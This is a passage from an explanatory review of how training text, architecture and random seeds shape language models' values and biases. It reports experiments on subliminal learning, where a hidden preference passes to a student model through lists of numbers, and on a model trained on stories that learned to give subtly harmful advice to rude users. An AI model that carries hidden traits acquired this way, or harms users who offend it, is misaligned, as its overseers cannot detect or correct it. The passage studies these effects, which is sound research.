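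This favours the view that the documents mostly taught expectations about a familiar kind of story. It is weaker evidence about values in general, because the documents were used only in midtraining. Anthropic reported more success in May 2026 with documents about the principles it wants its model Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs. This training improved behaviour in tests that looked very different from the training text. Richer descriptions of a character may therefore affect behaviour in a wider range of situations than worked answers to particular dilemmas do.

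Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that starting early can matter. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, which added only about 0.55% to the text. Each comment was a judgment of the document's subject based on a written set of principles. One model received the comments from the start, and another received the same comments only in midtraining.

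The researchers then used unfamiliar dilemmas to rank 16 values, much as LitmusValues does. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the model trained with the comments from the start. Learning and creativity still ranked highest for the midtraining version, as they did for the models trained without the comments. Late text had a strong effect in the original experiment, but the documents there closely matched the test. Text added late may be enough to teach a model the answers to a particular kind of question, while broader priorities take longer to form.

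Even the early comments reduced risky choices in the dilemmas only when post-training used answers written in the same style. A smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens showed no change in its priorities. As in the original experiment, the results are based on the probabilities the models assigned to the options, not on actions they took.

A model can also pick up preferences from stories without any AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes stories in which a human helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggests they dislike the task. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet work when offered an alternative. In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude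 users and in none with polite ones.

The models may have been learning about anyone who resembles the Assistant, since they took on more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and an expectation about how an "AI" behaves can't explain these results. If so, ordinary fiction and advice columns could shape an assistant's values as well as science fiction does. Who the text describes still matters, though. *Social Priors* (2026) finds that descriptions of people who use AI change how models trust and cooperate, and that text about misaligned AI has a different effect.

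Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared what a model endorses with what it chooses in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow a fairness charter regardless of cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the option that followed the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where following the charter cost more, the model still followed it 90% of the time.

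When 164 of those decisions (2%) favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%. The two versions of the model still endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested each combination of three base models and three kinds of text: documents about the charter, documents about AIs that maximise profit, and unrelated text. The models were two sizes of Gemma 3 and the larger GLM-4.5-Air. In all three, the choice of fine-tuning decisions affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of earlier text. But Gemma and GLM come from different developers and differ in both pretraining and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. The original four models avoid that problem but fill only one row of the invented table. OpenAI found the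 same order in another model, but did not set out to test whether network design altered the effect.

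## What happens when different architectures are trained on the same text?

Comparing Talkie with its modern twin shows what can change when the text differs and the network stays the same. To find the effect of architecture, researchers have to train different networks on the same text. Several teams have done this, but nearly all of them measured how well the models predict words or pass tests. On those measures, transformers and competing architectures usually perform similarly. The few tests related to values do find differences between models of different designs, mostly in gender stereotypes, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture.

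### How three designs process a sentence

To continue sensibly from the sentence "The bishop said that wives must obey, and his niece laughed," a model has to connect the opinion with the bishop and the laughter with the niece.

A transformer keeps a separate record of every token so far. At "laughed", the attention mechanism computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the information in the records. If "niece" gets a weight of 0.6 and "obey" gets 0.3, the result is mostly information about those two words. Because the records stay separate, a transformer can retrieve an exact name from thousands of words earlier. This could affect a model's values by helping it attribute opinions to the right speaker. Novels and newspapers contain many opinions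 that the writer is only reporting or mocking. A model that tracks who is speaking can learn that bishops say such things without becoming more likely to say them in its own answers.

Mamba keeps only a fixed-size running summary of the text it has read. At each token, it multiplies the old summary by one set of numbers and adds the new token multiplied by another. It computes both sets from the token itself, so it can preserve the summary at an unimportant word and discard more of it to make room for an important one. If the first multiplier stays at 0.99 for 50 tokens, about 60% of the earlier information survives, but at 0.9 only 0.5% does. A Mamba model might therefore retain that a long text is about obedience but not which of two characters favoured it. If that happened often in training, the model could absorb a blend of both characters' opinions.

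RWKV, a modern recurrent network, also carries a fixed-size summary. In its fourth version, each part of the summary is a weighted average of the earlier tokens, and a token's weight shrinks at a constant rate with each new token. Training sets a different rate for each part, so some parts cover the last few words and others cover whole paragraphs. Unlike in Mamba, later tokens can't change these rates, so the network can only emphasise an important token by giving it a larger weight when it is first read. The most recent opinion in a passage might therefore count for more than an earlier one, which here would favour the niece.

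These routes are conjectures. Losing track of the speaker does no harm in a corpus where everyone agrees, and it is unlikely in a sentence this short, which any of the three designs can handle.

### Three architectures, one corpus

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million weights, a Mamba model with 130 million and an RWKV model with 169 million. They trained each design with six seeds, making 18 models. For each seed, the three designs received the same web text in the same order, split by the same tokenizer. Each model trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

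Michaelov and colleagues then recorded the log-probability that each model gave to about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences. From the 80th training step onward, the models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, both between architectures and between random seeds. The predictions of all three architectures also went through the same phases, reflecting first how common each word is, then which word tends to follow another, then longer sequences. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest influence on this development.

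Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common. Since 0.93² is about 0.86, any two of these models shared at least 86% of the variation in their word probabilities.

Models can reach much of this agreement simply by learning which words are common. If they all give common words like "the" a high probability and rare words like "heron" a low one, their predictions will correlate strongly. The correlation reached 0.93 just 2% of the way through training, when the models had learned little else. But in Yahia and colleagues' experiment, the link between stereotype scores and the corpus became reliable only after about 2,000 steps. Two models can therefore agree closely on word probabilities before either has any values to compare.

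Models that agree on nearly every word can also differ on the few that express a moral view. Suppose two models give identical probabilities to 9,990 of 10,000 test words. Each of the other ten words completes a moral verdict, and one model gives "wrong" seven times the probability the other does. If log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 across the test (an invented but plausible figure), the overall correlation is still above 0.999. Far larger disagreements about morals would fit within the unshared 14%. Such disagreements were also hard to find in the test sentences, because Michaelov and colleagues kept only those that a classifier gave at most a 10% chance of being toxic.

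### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment from 2026 came much closer to a full factorial design. The researchers chose one published training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained a small model with each of the 49 combinations and scored it on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

To look for interaction, they predicted each score by adding a recipe effect and a corpus effect to the overall average. This sum explained 88% of the variance, so a better corpus helped old and new recipes by roughly similar amounts, as in the invented table. The remaining 12% includes both chance and any interaction, and the two can't be separated because the grid has only one run per cell.

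The researchers also calculated how much less computation a model needed to reach a given score. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in the corpus cut the computation needed 12.0-fold, and improvements in the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The corpus gain is about three times as large if the two factors are compared directly, but about twice as large if they are counted in doublings (3.6 against 1.9). Even with a result this clear, the answer to "how much" depends on the measure used.

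This grid measures ability, and values may not divide in the same way. Removing junk pages from a corpus can raise test scores without changing the opinions in it. Most of the corpora were also different selections from the same web crawl, so they are more like the two web scrapes in the invented example than like talkie's library.

The recipes are also a poor test of architecture, because each one specifies not only the network's design but also the algorithm that adjusts the weights and how large the adjustments are at each point in training. All seven are for transformers. Many of their newer ideas help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, which doesn't benefit a small model.

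Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, included Mamba and asked a question closer to values: which kinds of text does a model become good at predicting? They used loss, a measure of prediction error, and proceeded as follows:

1. They saved copies of a model throughout its training and measured each copy's loss on two kinds of text, such as educational web pages and the correct answers to a common-sense test.
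2. They plotted one loss against the other, so that the copies formed a curve.
3. They changed one factor, retrained the model and checked whether its copies fell on the same curve.

Across more than 6,000 saved copies, changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially and changing the tokenizer shifted it moderately. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba hardly moved it. So a transformer and a Mamba model that predict educational web pages equally well also predict the other texts about equally well.

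That counts against the idea that different designs absorb very different mixtures from the same corpus. But loss is an average over many sentences, so it could miss a few moral disagreements, just as the correlation could. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the designs share built-in tendencies or merely arrive at similar solutions.

### Similar predictions, different internal patterns

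Two networks can give similar answers while organising text differently inside. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal activity of a Mamba model with that of four transformers, all with 1 to 2 billion weights. The researchers gave each model the same 160 short texts and, for each text, identified which other text produced the most similar activity.

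At the final layer, two transformers had the same neighbour for 39% of texts on average, while Mamba and a transformer did for 23%. With a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%. Two unrelated models would match on less than 1% of texts, so Mamba still has a lot in common with the transformers.

The five models were not all trained on the same corpus, so architecture may not be the cause. But Mamba and one of the transformers, Pythia, were both trained on a public corpus called the Pile, and they matched each other less well than Pythia matched transformers from other developers. This makes architecture a more likely cause.

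The method may also have exaggerated the gap. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the activity over all the tokens in a text, and found signs that averaging works less well for Mamba than for transformers. When they instead fitted a formula to translate one model's activity into another's, pairs that included Mamba were no longer the weakest, and the best translation was between Mamba and a transformer. Much of the difference may therefore be in how Mamba arranges information, which doesn't necessarily affect its answers.

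### Design choices that matter in long texts

Even small changes to a transformer can have large effects when the text is long. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 transformers of 7 to 8 billion weights on the same data in the same order. They varied four details on which well-known models differ:

- how the network rescales its internal numbers;
- whether groups of attention heads (the parallel units that perform attention) share their stored records;
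- whether most layers can look back only 4,096 tokens;
- how long the passages are in pretraining.

Most of these choices made little difference alone, but combinations of three or more lowered scores on long documents by up to 47%, from 56.4 in the best model to 29.9 in the worst. The effect of a choice also depended on the others. Limiting how much of the preceding text most layers could use lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model whose heads kept separate records, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them. Bertsch and colleagues found that the models' average scores on 16 ordinary short-text tests explained only 17% of the later variation on long documents.

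Michaelov and colleagues tested their models on single sentences, which would not reveal effects like these. The interaction also resembles the invented architecture C, because a detail with almost no effect on average can matter a great deal in one combination.

The gap between transformers and state-space models is even wider. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion weights on the same text, then gave them a phone book and asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right with phone books of up to about 4,000 tokens. The Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". A hybrid, with four attention layers among its Mamba layers,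 handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens after extra training on long texts.

Fuzzy memory gives some support to the conjecture about attribution, and it could also matter after training. If a developer puts a rule at the start of a long conversation, a pure Mamba model might keep the rule's general topic but lose its exact terms. It could then behave differently from a transformer even if both gave the same answers to a short questionnaire.

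### Preferences before training

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers favour certain tokens before any training. The researchers fed random strings of tokens to an untrained network and recorded the token it predicted next. One token, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, came up 58.5 times as often as it would by chance.

Two features of the design make the network favour a particular token. A function inside each layer treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the network's activity in a similar direction whatever the input. Attention then averages the tokens of a text together, which strengthens the push. The starting weights determine the direction, and therefore the token. In a network with 1.2 billion weights based on GPT-2, it was token 23,062 with one seed and token 20,694 with another.

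Architecture also affects how strong the preference is. In small networks of the same depth and width, the favourite token made up between 2.6 and 6.75% of predictions in a GPT-2 design, but less than 0.1% in a Llama 2 design. Traces of the initial bias last through training, and Li and colleagues used them to tell apart trained models that differed only in their random seed.

An untrained network therefore already assigns some tokens higher probabilities than others, but these biases are unrelated to what words mean. The token it ranks as most probable is as likely to be part of "cabbage" as part of "duty". The biases could make two networks with the same architecture differ by chance, but they give no reason to expect transformers in general to favour a particular moral view.

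### Direct tests of bias

*Societal Biases in Language Generation*, a 2021 survey, found relatively few studies of how architecture affects bias. In one of those studies, translation systems with separate components for each language showed less gender bias than systems that shared components across languages, because the separate components encoded more information about gender.

In *Seq vs Seq*, the best-matched test since then, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same text. The models had between 17 million and 1 billion weights. One model in each pair was a decoder, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token, like the models behind today's chatbots. The other was an encoder, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it.

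Each model chose a male, female or neutral pronoun for sentences about people in various occupations. Encoders and decoders both leaned towards male pronouns, decoders slightly more. Encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did, and larger decoders chose male pronouns less often than smaller ones.

Weller and colleagues attribute the neutral pronouns to the encoders' training objective. But encoders and decoders also differ in which words they can use as context, and the researchers had to score them differently. They had encoders fill in a blank, but for decoders they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Any of these three differences could explain the result. The lean towards male pronouns, which both share, more probably comes from the text.

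Waleffe and colleagues included one test related to honesty, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions. After training on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer and the pure Mamba model scored almost the same, at 35.5% and 35.7%, while the hybrid scored 38.7%. The hybrid also beat the transformer on the other eleven standard tests, so its lead probably reflects greater ability rather than greater honesty.

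Their results on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test show how comparing values across architectures can mislead. The table gives the scores of models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and shown five worked examples before answering.

| How the model answers | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter from A to D | 46% | 28% | 29% |
| Probability of each answer's full text | 39% | 39% | 38% |

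Guessing would give a score of 25%. The Mamba models had learned about as much as the transformer but had trouble matching an answer to its letter, so they would have answered a moral dilemma with lettered options almost at random. A researcher could easily mistake that for a difference in values between architectures.

### Models that write out of order

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and a separate rule sets the order. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that this rule can change who appears in a story. When they asked LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, for stories about a manager, the model's own probabilities made the main character a woman 66% of the time. With the default rule, only 21% of the stories had a female manager.

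At each step, the model draws a candidate word for every blank, and the rule keeps the most probable ones. If "he" is more probable than "she", a "he" usually stays, while a "she" often becomes a blank again and the model redraws it. Che and colleagues estimate that in LLaDA this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3. The odds of an option with a 40% probability therefore fall from 0.67 to 0.29, and it appears only 22% of the time.

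That alone can't turn a majority of women into a minority. But the rule also starts with the words the model is most confident about, and in these stories the early words tended to suit a man. The effect grew when the model wrote faster by filling more blanks per step. For occupations where LLaDA's own probabilities were roughly even between men and women, 55% of the main characters were men when it filled one blank per step and 80% when it filled four.

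Rules of this kind also changed the opinions the model expressed, even though its weights stayed the same. On 250 questions from international opinion surveys, they concentrated its answers on the most probable option, so the model appeared more certain than its own probabilities implied. Left-to-right models avoid this problem when each word is drawn according to its probability, because this reproduces the model's own distribution exactly, but users often choose settings that favour likelier words.

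In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in three diffusion models. They asked the models questions about two people from different social groups, without giving enough information to tell which person was the right answer. The bias score was the number of answers that followed a stereotype minus the number that went against it, divided by the total number of answers. Each model's score changed by more than 40% across 24 combinations of settings, and the ranking of the models from least to most biased also changed.

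Despite this, the diffusion models, like left-to-right models, followed stereotypes when a question lacked information and mostly ignored them when the text gave the answer. Saito and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds inherit their bias from training data. That is plausible, but the diffusion models did not share a training corpus with any left-to-right model in the study, and one of the three, Dream, started from the weights of a left-to-right model.

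Che and colleagues also offer evidence that the stereotypes come from the training text. Across 60 occupations, LLaDA's own probability of a female character correlated at 0.80 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. The network could only have learned that from its training data. The way it generates text then distorts what it learned, so this effect of design depends on the associations in the corpus.

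### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a comparison of moral values, or of toxic writing, in transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks trained on the same text. The models needed for a good comparison already exist. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, a public transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. They trained this hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using nearly the same procedure. It needed 49% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3 on a broad test of knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not consider what the change of architecture means for safety.

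The same post-training can affect two architectures differently. After training on identical preference data, the hybrid scored 13 points higher than Olmo 3 on a test of chat answers but 12 points lower on a test of reasoning. Architecture may not be the whole explanation, because the hybrid's scores also dropped sharply if the software rounded numbers incorrectly, and the two models differ slightly in their midtraining and in some of their post-training examples. With only one model of each design, a small difference in values could also be due to chance.

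The 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues released would help separate the effects of architecture from random variation between training runs, since they include six seeds of each architecture. Running stereotype tests on them would take little compute, but models this small, trained on only 2 billion tokens, may have learned too little for the results to mean much.

All the models in both sets learned from modern text, so comparing them could not show whether architecture changes how strongly a network responds to its corpus. Testing that would take something like training one Mamba model on talkie's library and another on the modern twin's web pages.

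## How does the effect of the corpus compare with chance differences between training runs?

Most of the experiments so far trained one model on each corpus, so a difference between two models could be due to chance. On two stereotype tests, the scores of ten copies of one model that differ only in their random seed vary about 70% as much as the scores of 25 models that were each trained on a different corpus. But nearly all of those corpora are modern English web text, so we can't conclude much from this comparison about text from another era.

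### Why identical runs drift apart

A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the text. The order matters because each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of five transformers, with 14 to 410 million weights, until they had ten runs of each. Their software shuffled the documents before joining them into fixed-length passages, so a new seed also changed which documents appeared together.

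Training runs can end with different weights even when they share the same starting weights and data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines three published models that were supposed to differ from an original in their starting weights, but turned out to share both its starting weights and its data order. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the text in a different order. Some small disturbance during training must have caused the difference.

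The differences between runs shrink and grow during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the word probabilities of five runs at each model size. Between about the 16th and 256th training steps, the runs became much more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while those of the smallest ended up about as different as they had been at the start.

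The runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "with". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions of rare words were less alike after training than before. This matters for values because moral verdicts usually depend on adjectives and verbs.

The runs in *PolyPythias* also gave different answers to many multiple-choice questions, although nearly all runs of the same size had similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a value of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%.

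### Ten seeds and 25 corpora

Yahia and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of seeds and corpora. They measured the effect of the seed on the ten *PolyPythias* runs with 410 million weights, all trained on the same corpus, the Pile. They measured the effect of the corpus on models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which share one design with 1 billion weights but were trained on 25 different corpora. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical model is from the average.

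| Stereotype score | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 corpora |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| StereoSet, overall | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |

The right-hand column includes chance as well as the effect of the corpus, because Yahia and colleagues tested only one run per corpus. If the two are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total, so we can subtract the square for chance to get the corpus's share. For CrowS-Pairs, 1.77² is 3.13 and 1.21² is 1.46, which leaves 1.67 for the corpus, or 53% of the variation. The same calculation gives 46% for StereoSet.

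This assumes that chance affects both sets of models equally, which is doubtful. The models in the second set are more than twice as large, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models end up more alike. Van der Wal and colleagues report that two of the ten runs, 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in prediction error during training and ended with abnormally low accuracy. These two runs also had the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores, 50.09% and 48.84%.

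Without the unstable runs, the standard deviation across seeds falls from 1.21 to 0.73, and the corpus's share of the variation rises from 53% to 83%. On StereoSet, the corpus's share rises from 46% to 74%. Leaving these runs out isn't clearly right, because instability is also a matter of chance and could have affected the run for one of the 25 corpora too. The corpus probably accounts for between about half and four-fifths of the variation in the overall scores.

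The two sets of models also differ in design, corpus and amount of training text, so they can't be treated as a single experiment. The 25 models averaged 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs and the ten seed runs averaged 51.3%. That gap of about 6 points is larger than most of the differences within either set, and any of those three factors could have caused it.

Magnusson and colleagues trained three models of this size to completion on each of the 25 corpora, but Yahia and colleagues tested only one model per corpus. Running the stereotype tests on the other 50 models would separate the effect of the corpus from chance differences between runs, with little extra work and no new training.

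Comparing the last few saved copies of a model from a single training run may give a rough estimate of how much its score depends on chance, with even less computing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Tests on which these models' scores varied widely were usually also tests on which a single model's score fluctuated between copies saved near the end of training. However, they studied tests of ability, and no one seems to have checked whether this works for stereotypes.

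### When a test has too few questions

The physical-appearance score ranged over 19.44 points across the ten seeds, from 45.83% to 65.28%. This category has only 72 pairs of sentences, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. If every model had chosen between the sentences in each pair by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of the scores would have been 5.9 points, almost exactly the value in the table.

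The same score varied less across the 25 corpora than across the seeds, so there is no sign that the corpus affected it. Gender scores, which are based on 320 pairs, varied about twice as much across corpora as across seeds. Race scores varied equally across corpora and seeds on CrowS-Pairs, but on StereoSet they varied more across corpora (1.76 points against 1.10).

Van der Wal et al. suspect that much of the variation they found in gender-bias scores comes from short tests and badly written questions rather than real differences between the models. The percentage score makes this worse because it counts a tiny preference for one sentence the same as a strong one, so a trivial change in probability can reverse the result for a pair of sentences. Averaging the differences in log-probability would avoid this. Magnusson et al. and Heineman et al. both found that using probabilities directly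 often made tests of ability more reliable.

### Which corpus effects are larger than chance?

A difference between two models includes chance variation from both runs, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single run. Based on the figures for all ten seeds, the standard deviation of a difference is about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. Differences smaller than twice these amounts, 3.4 and 2.4 points, could easily be due to chance.

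By this standard, many of the corpus effects are unconvincing. Five of the 25 models were trained on Dolma 1.7, DCLM-Baseline, or mixtures of the two in different proportions.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 60.97% | 61.82% | 61.40% | 63.49% | 61.92% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.17% | 57.66% | 58.56% | 58.62% | 59.15% |

The StereoSet scores go up and down as the share increases, and their range is smaller than the 2.94-point range across the ten seeds. The CrowS-Pairs scores also span only about 3 points, but they rise at every step. Five scores that differed only by chance would consistently rise or consistently fall one time in 60, so the steady rise is modest evidence of a real effect.

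Yahia and colleagues also found that the same quality filter could have opposite effects. The researchers who built the corpora used a program to rate web pages and kept only the top 10%. The CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.70 points when they applied this filter to a corpus called Falcon+CC, but fell by 1.85 points with DCLM-Baseline. One possible reason is that DCLM-Baseline had already been filtered for quality, so the second filter removed a different kind of page.

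The filter's effect differed by 5.55 points between the two corpora. This difference is calculated from four separate runs and has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so chance is an unlikely but plausible explanation. On StereoSet, the filter raised the score for both corpora, by 2.00 and 1.00 points.

Stricter filtering had the clearest effect. When the researchers kept only the 10% of DCLM-Baseline that another program rated most educational, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% to 55.40%, and when they kept only 3%, it fell to 52.00%, close to no overall preference. The total drop of 7.15 points is about four times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. The StereoSet score also fell with each stricter filter. FineWeb-Edu, a separate corpus of educational web pages, gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 57.19%, so educational content may not be the whole reason for the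 drop.

### How stereotypes get from the text into the model

To measure the link between stereotypes and the corpus, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the key words of each test sentence appear within 40 words of each other in samples of the models' own corpora. They compared each count with what the words' separate frequencies would predict:

score = log₂ (probability of the two words together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

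If two words appear together eight times as often as expected, their score is 3, because 2³ = 8. If "Italy" and "lazy" score 3 while "Italy" and "diligent" score 1, the difference of 2 means that the ratio of actual to expected appearances is four times as high for the first pair as for the second.

The larger this difference was for a pair of sentences, the more the models tended to prefer the stereotyped one. The link remained after accounting for word frequency and sentence length. It appeared in two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and in most categories of stereotype.

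It also appeared very early, becoming reliable after about 2,000 steps, which is about 0.1% of pretraining for OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. The stereotype scores rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model was also rapidly improving at predicting words, and changed little afterward. The models seem to learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. That could also explain why the two unstable seeds had such low CrowS-Pairs scores, since a model that has learned less from its corpus may have picked up fewer of its stereotypes.

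This evidence is still a correlation, but an older experiment tested the effect of changing which words appear together. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with different random seeds. They then trained each copy a little further on text in which a program had randomly swapped "he" and "she", to weaken the link between gender and words such as "nurse".

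To measure bias, the researchers tested how the models linked pronouns to 60 occupations, then correlated each model's leanings with the proportions of men and women in those jobs. Before the extra training on altered text, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. The training lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, a statistically significant drop, but the range across seeds was nearly four times as large.

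They could detect this drop because they compared each copy with itself before and after, which cancelled out most of the chance variation from the original run. When they trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, the average bias fell further, to 0.19. But these were separate runs with their own chance variation, and even with 25 models on each side, the additional drop was not statistically significant. With only one model of each kind, a researcher could easily have concluded that swapping the pronouns made the bias worse.

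### Why more distant text could matter more

The 25 corpora come mostly from modern English web pages, and many are filtered versions or mixtures of the others. Because they are so similar, like the two web scrapes in the invented example, a small effect here does not contradict a large effect from training on Victorian books or partisan news.

Even switching from web pages to an encyclopedia can change which biases a model learns. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT models of four sizes on Wikipedia, on a large web crawl, or on both. The web-trained models generally completed sentences about groups such as Muslims and elderly people with more negative words. As model size increased, gender stereotypes grew slightly in the models trained on Wikipedia but seemed to shrink in those trained on the web.

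The training texts differed in similar ways. Sentences about most of these groups were more negative in the web crawl, while Wikipedia more often used male pronouns near words such as "professor" and "teacher". Ali and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the small trends in gender bias could be due to chance. The difference in negative language is more convincing because it appeared at several sizes.

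Chance differences between runs also matter for interpreting the earlier experiment on text about AI, which had one model per condition. Good examples improved the score by 36 points. Chance could easily produce an improvement that large only if the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than twice that of the physical-appearance score. The model given bad examples throughout unexpectedly ended up better than the unfiltered one, but chance could easily produce that difference with a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

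## Does a model pick up preferences more readily from a model like itself?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach similar scores with different weights, and the difference in weights affects what each model learns later. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model with a favourite animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists often comes to share the favourite. The effect is much stronger when the second model is a copy of the first than when the two only have the same design.

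### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) breaks their experiment into four steps:

1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a preference, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing short lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers.
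3. They train a second model, the student, on thousands of these replies. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change every weight freely, and 87% of the time when it could make only a very restricted kind of change.

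Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass between different base models. They explained that the transfer depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Giving the teacher a preference changes its weights slightly, which also changes the numbers it writes. Suppose that raising one weight makes a network more likely both to name owls and to write 87. A student that starts with the same weights can imitate the teacher's extra 87s by raising that weight, which also makes it name owls more often. In a different network, the weights that affect how often it writes 87 may have nothing to do with owls.

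A little algebra makes the argument exact for small changes. Let *d* be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by *Jd*. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step to reduce its squared error moves in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that step and *d* is

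*dᵀJᵀJd* = |*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the student has different weights, its table differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive, negative or zero.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model that counted letters correctly 97.6% of the time. A student from the same Qwen model, trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, became about 17 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

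### Varying one kind of likeness at a time

Two copies of a model have the same starting weights (those before pretraining), data order, corpus, size and design, so comparing copies with unrelated models can't show which of these matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied them separately, mostly using versions of Pythia with 160 million weights.

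The researchers trained each teacher on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. Each teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers trained students on 10,000 of these lists. They measured a student's preference by the probability it gave to the animal's name after 50 new openings of the same kind. For each pair of models, they used about ten teachers and at least 30 combinations of training settings. They also trained control students on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference.

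A student counted as a success only if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control for that pair of models. The table shows the share of successful students and their median gain over the matching control.

| Teacher and student | Share that beat every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
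| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

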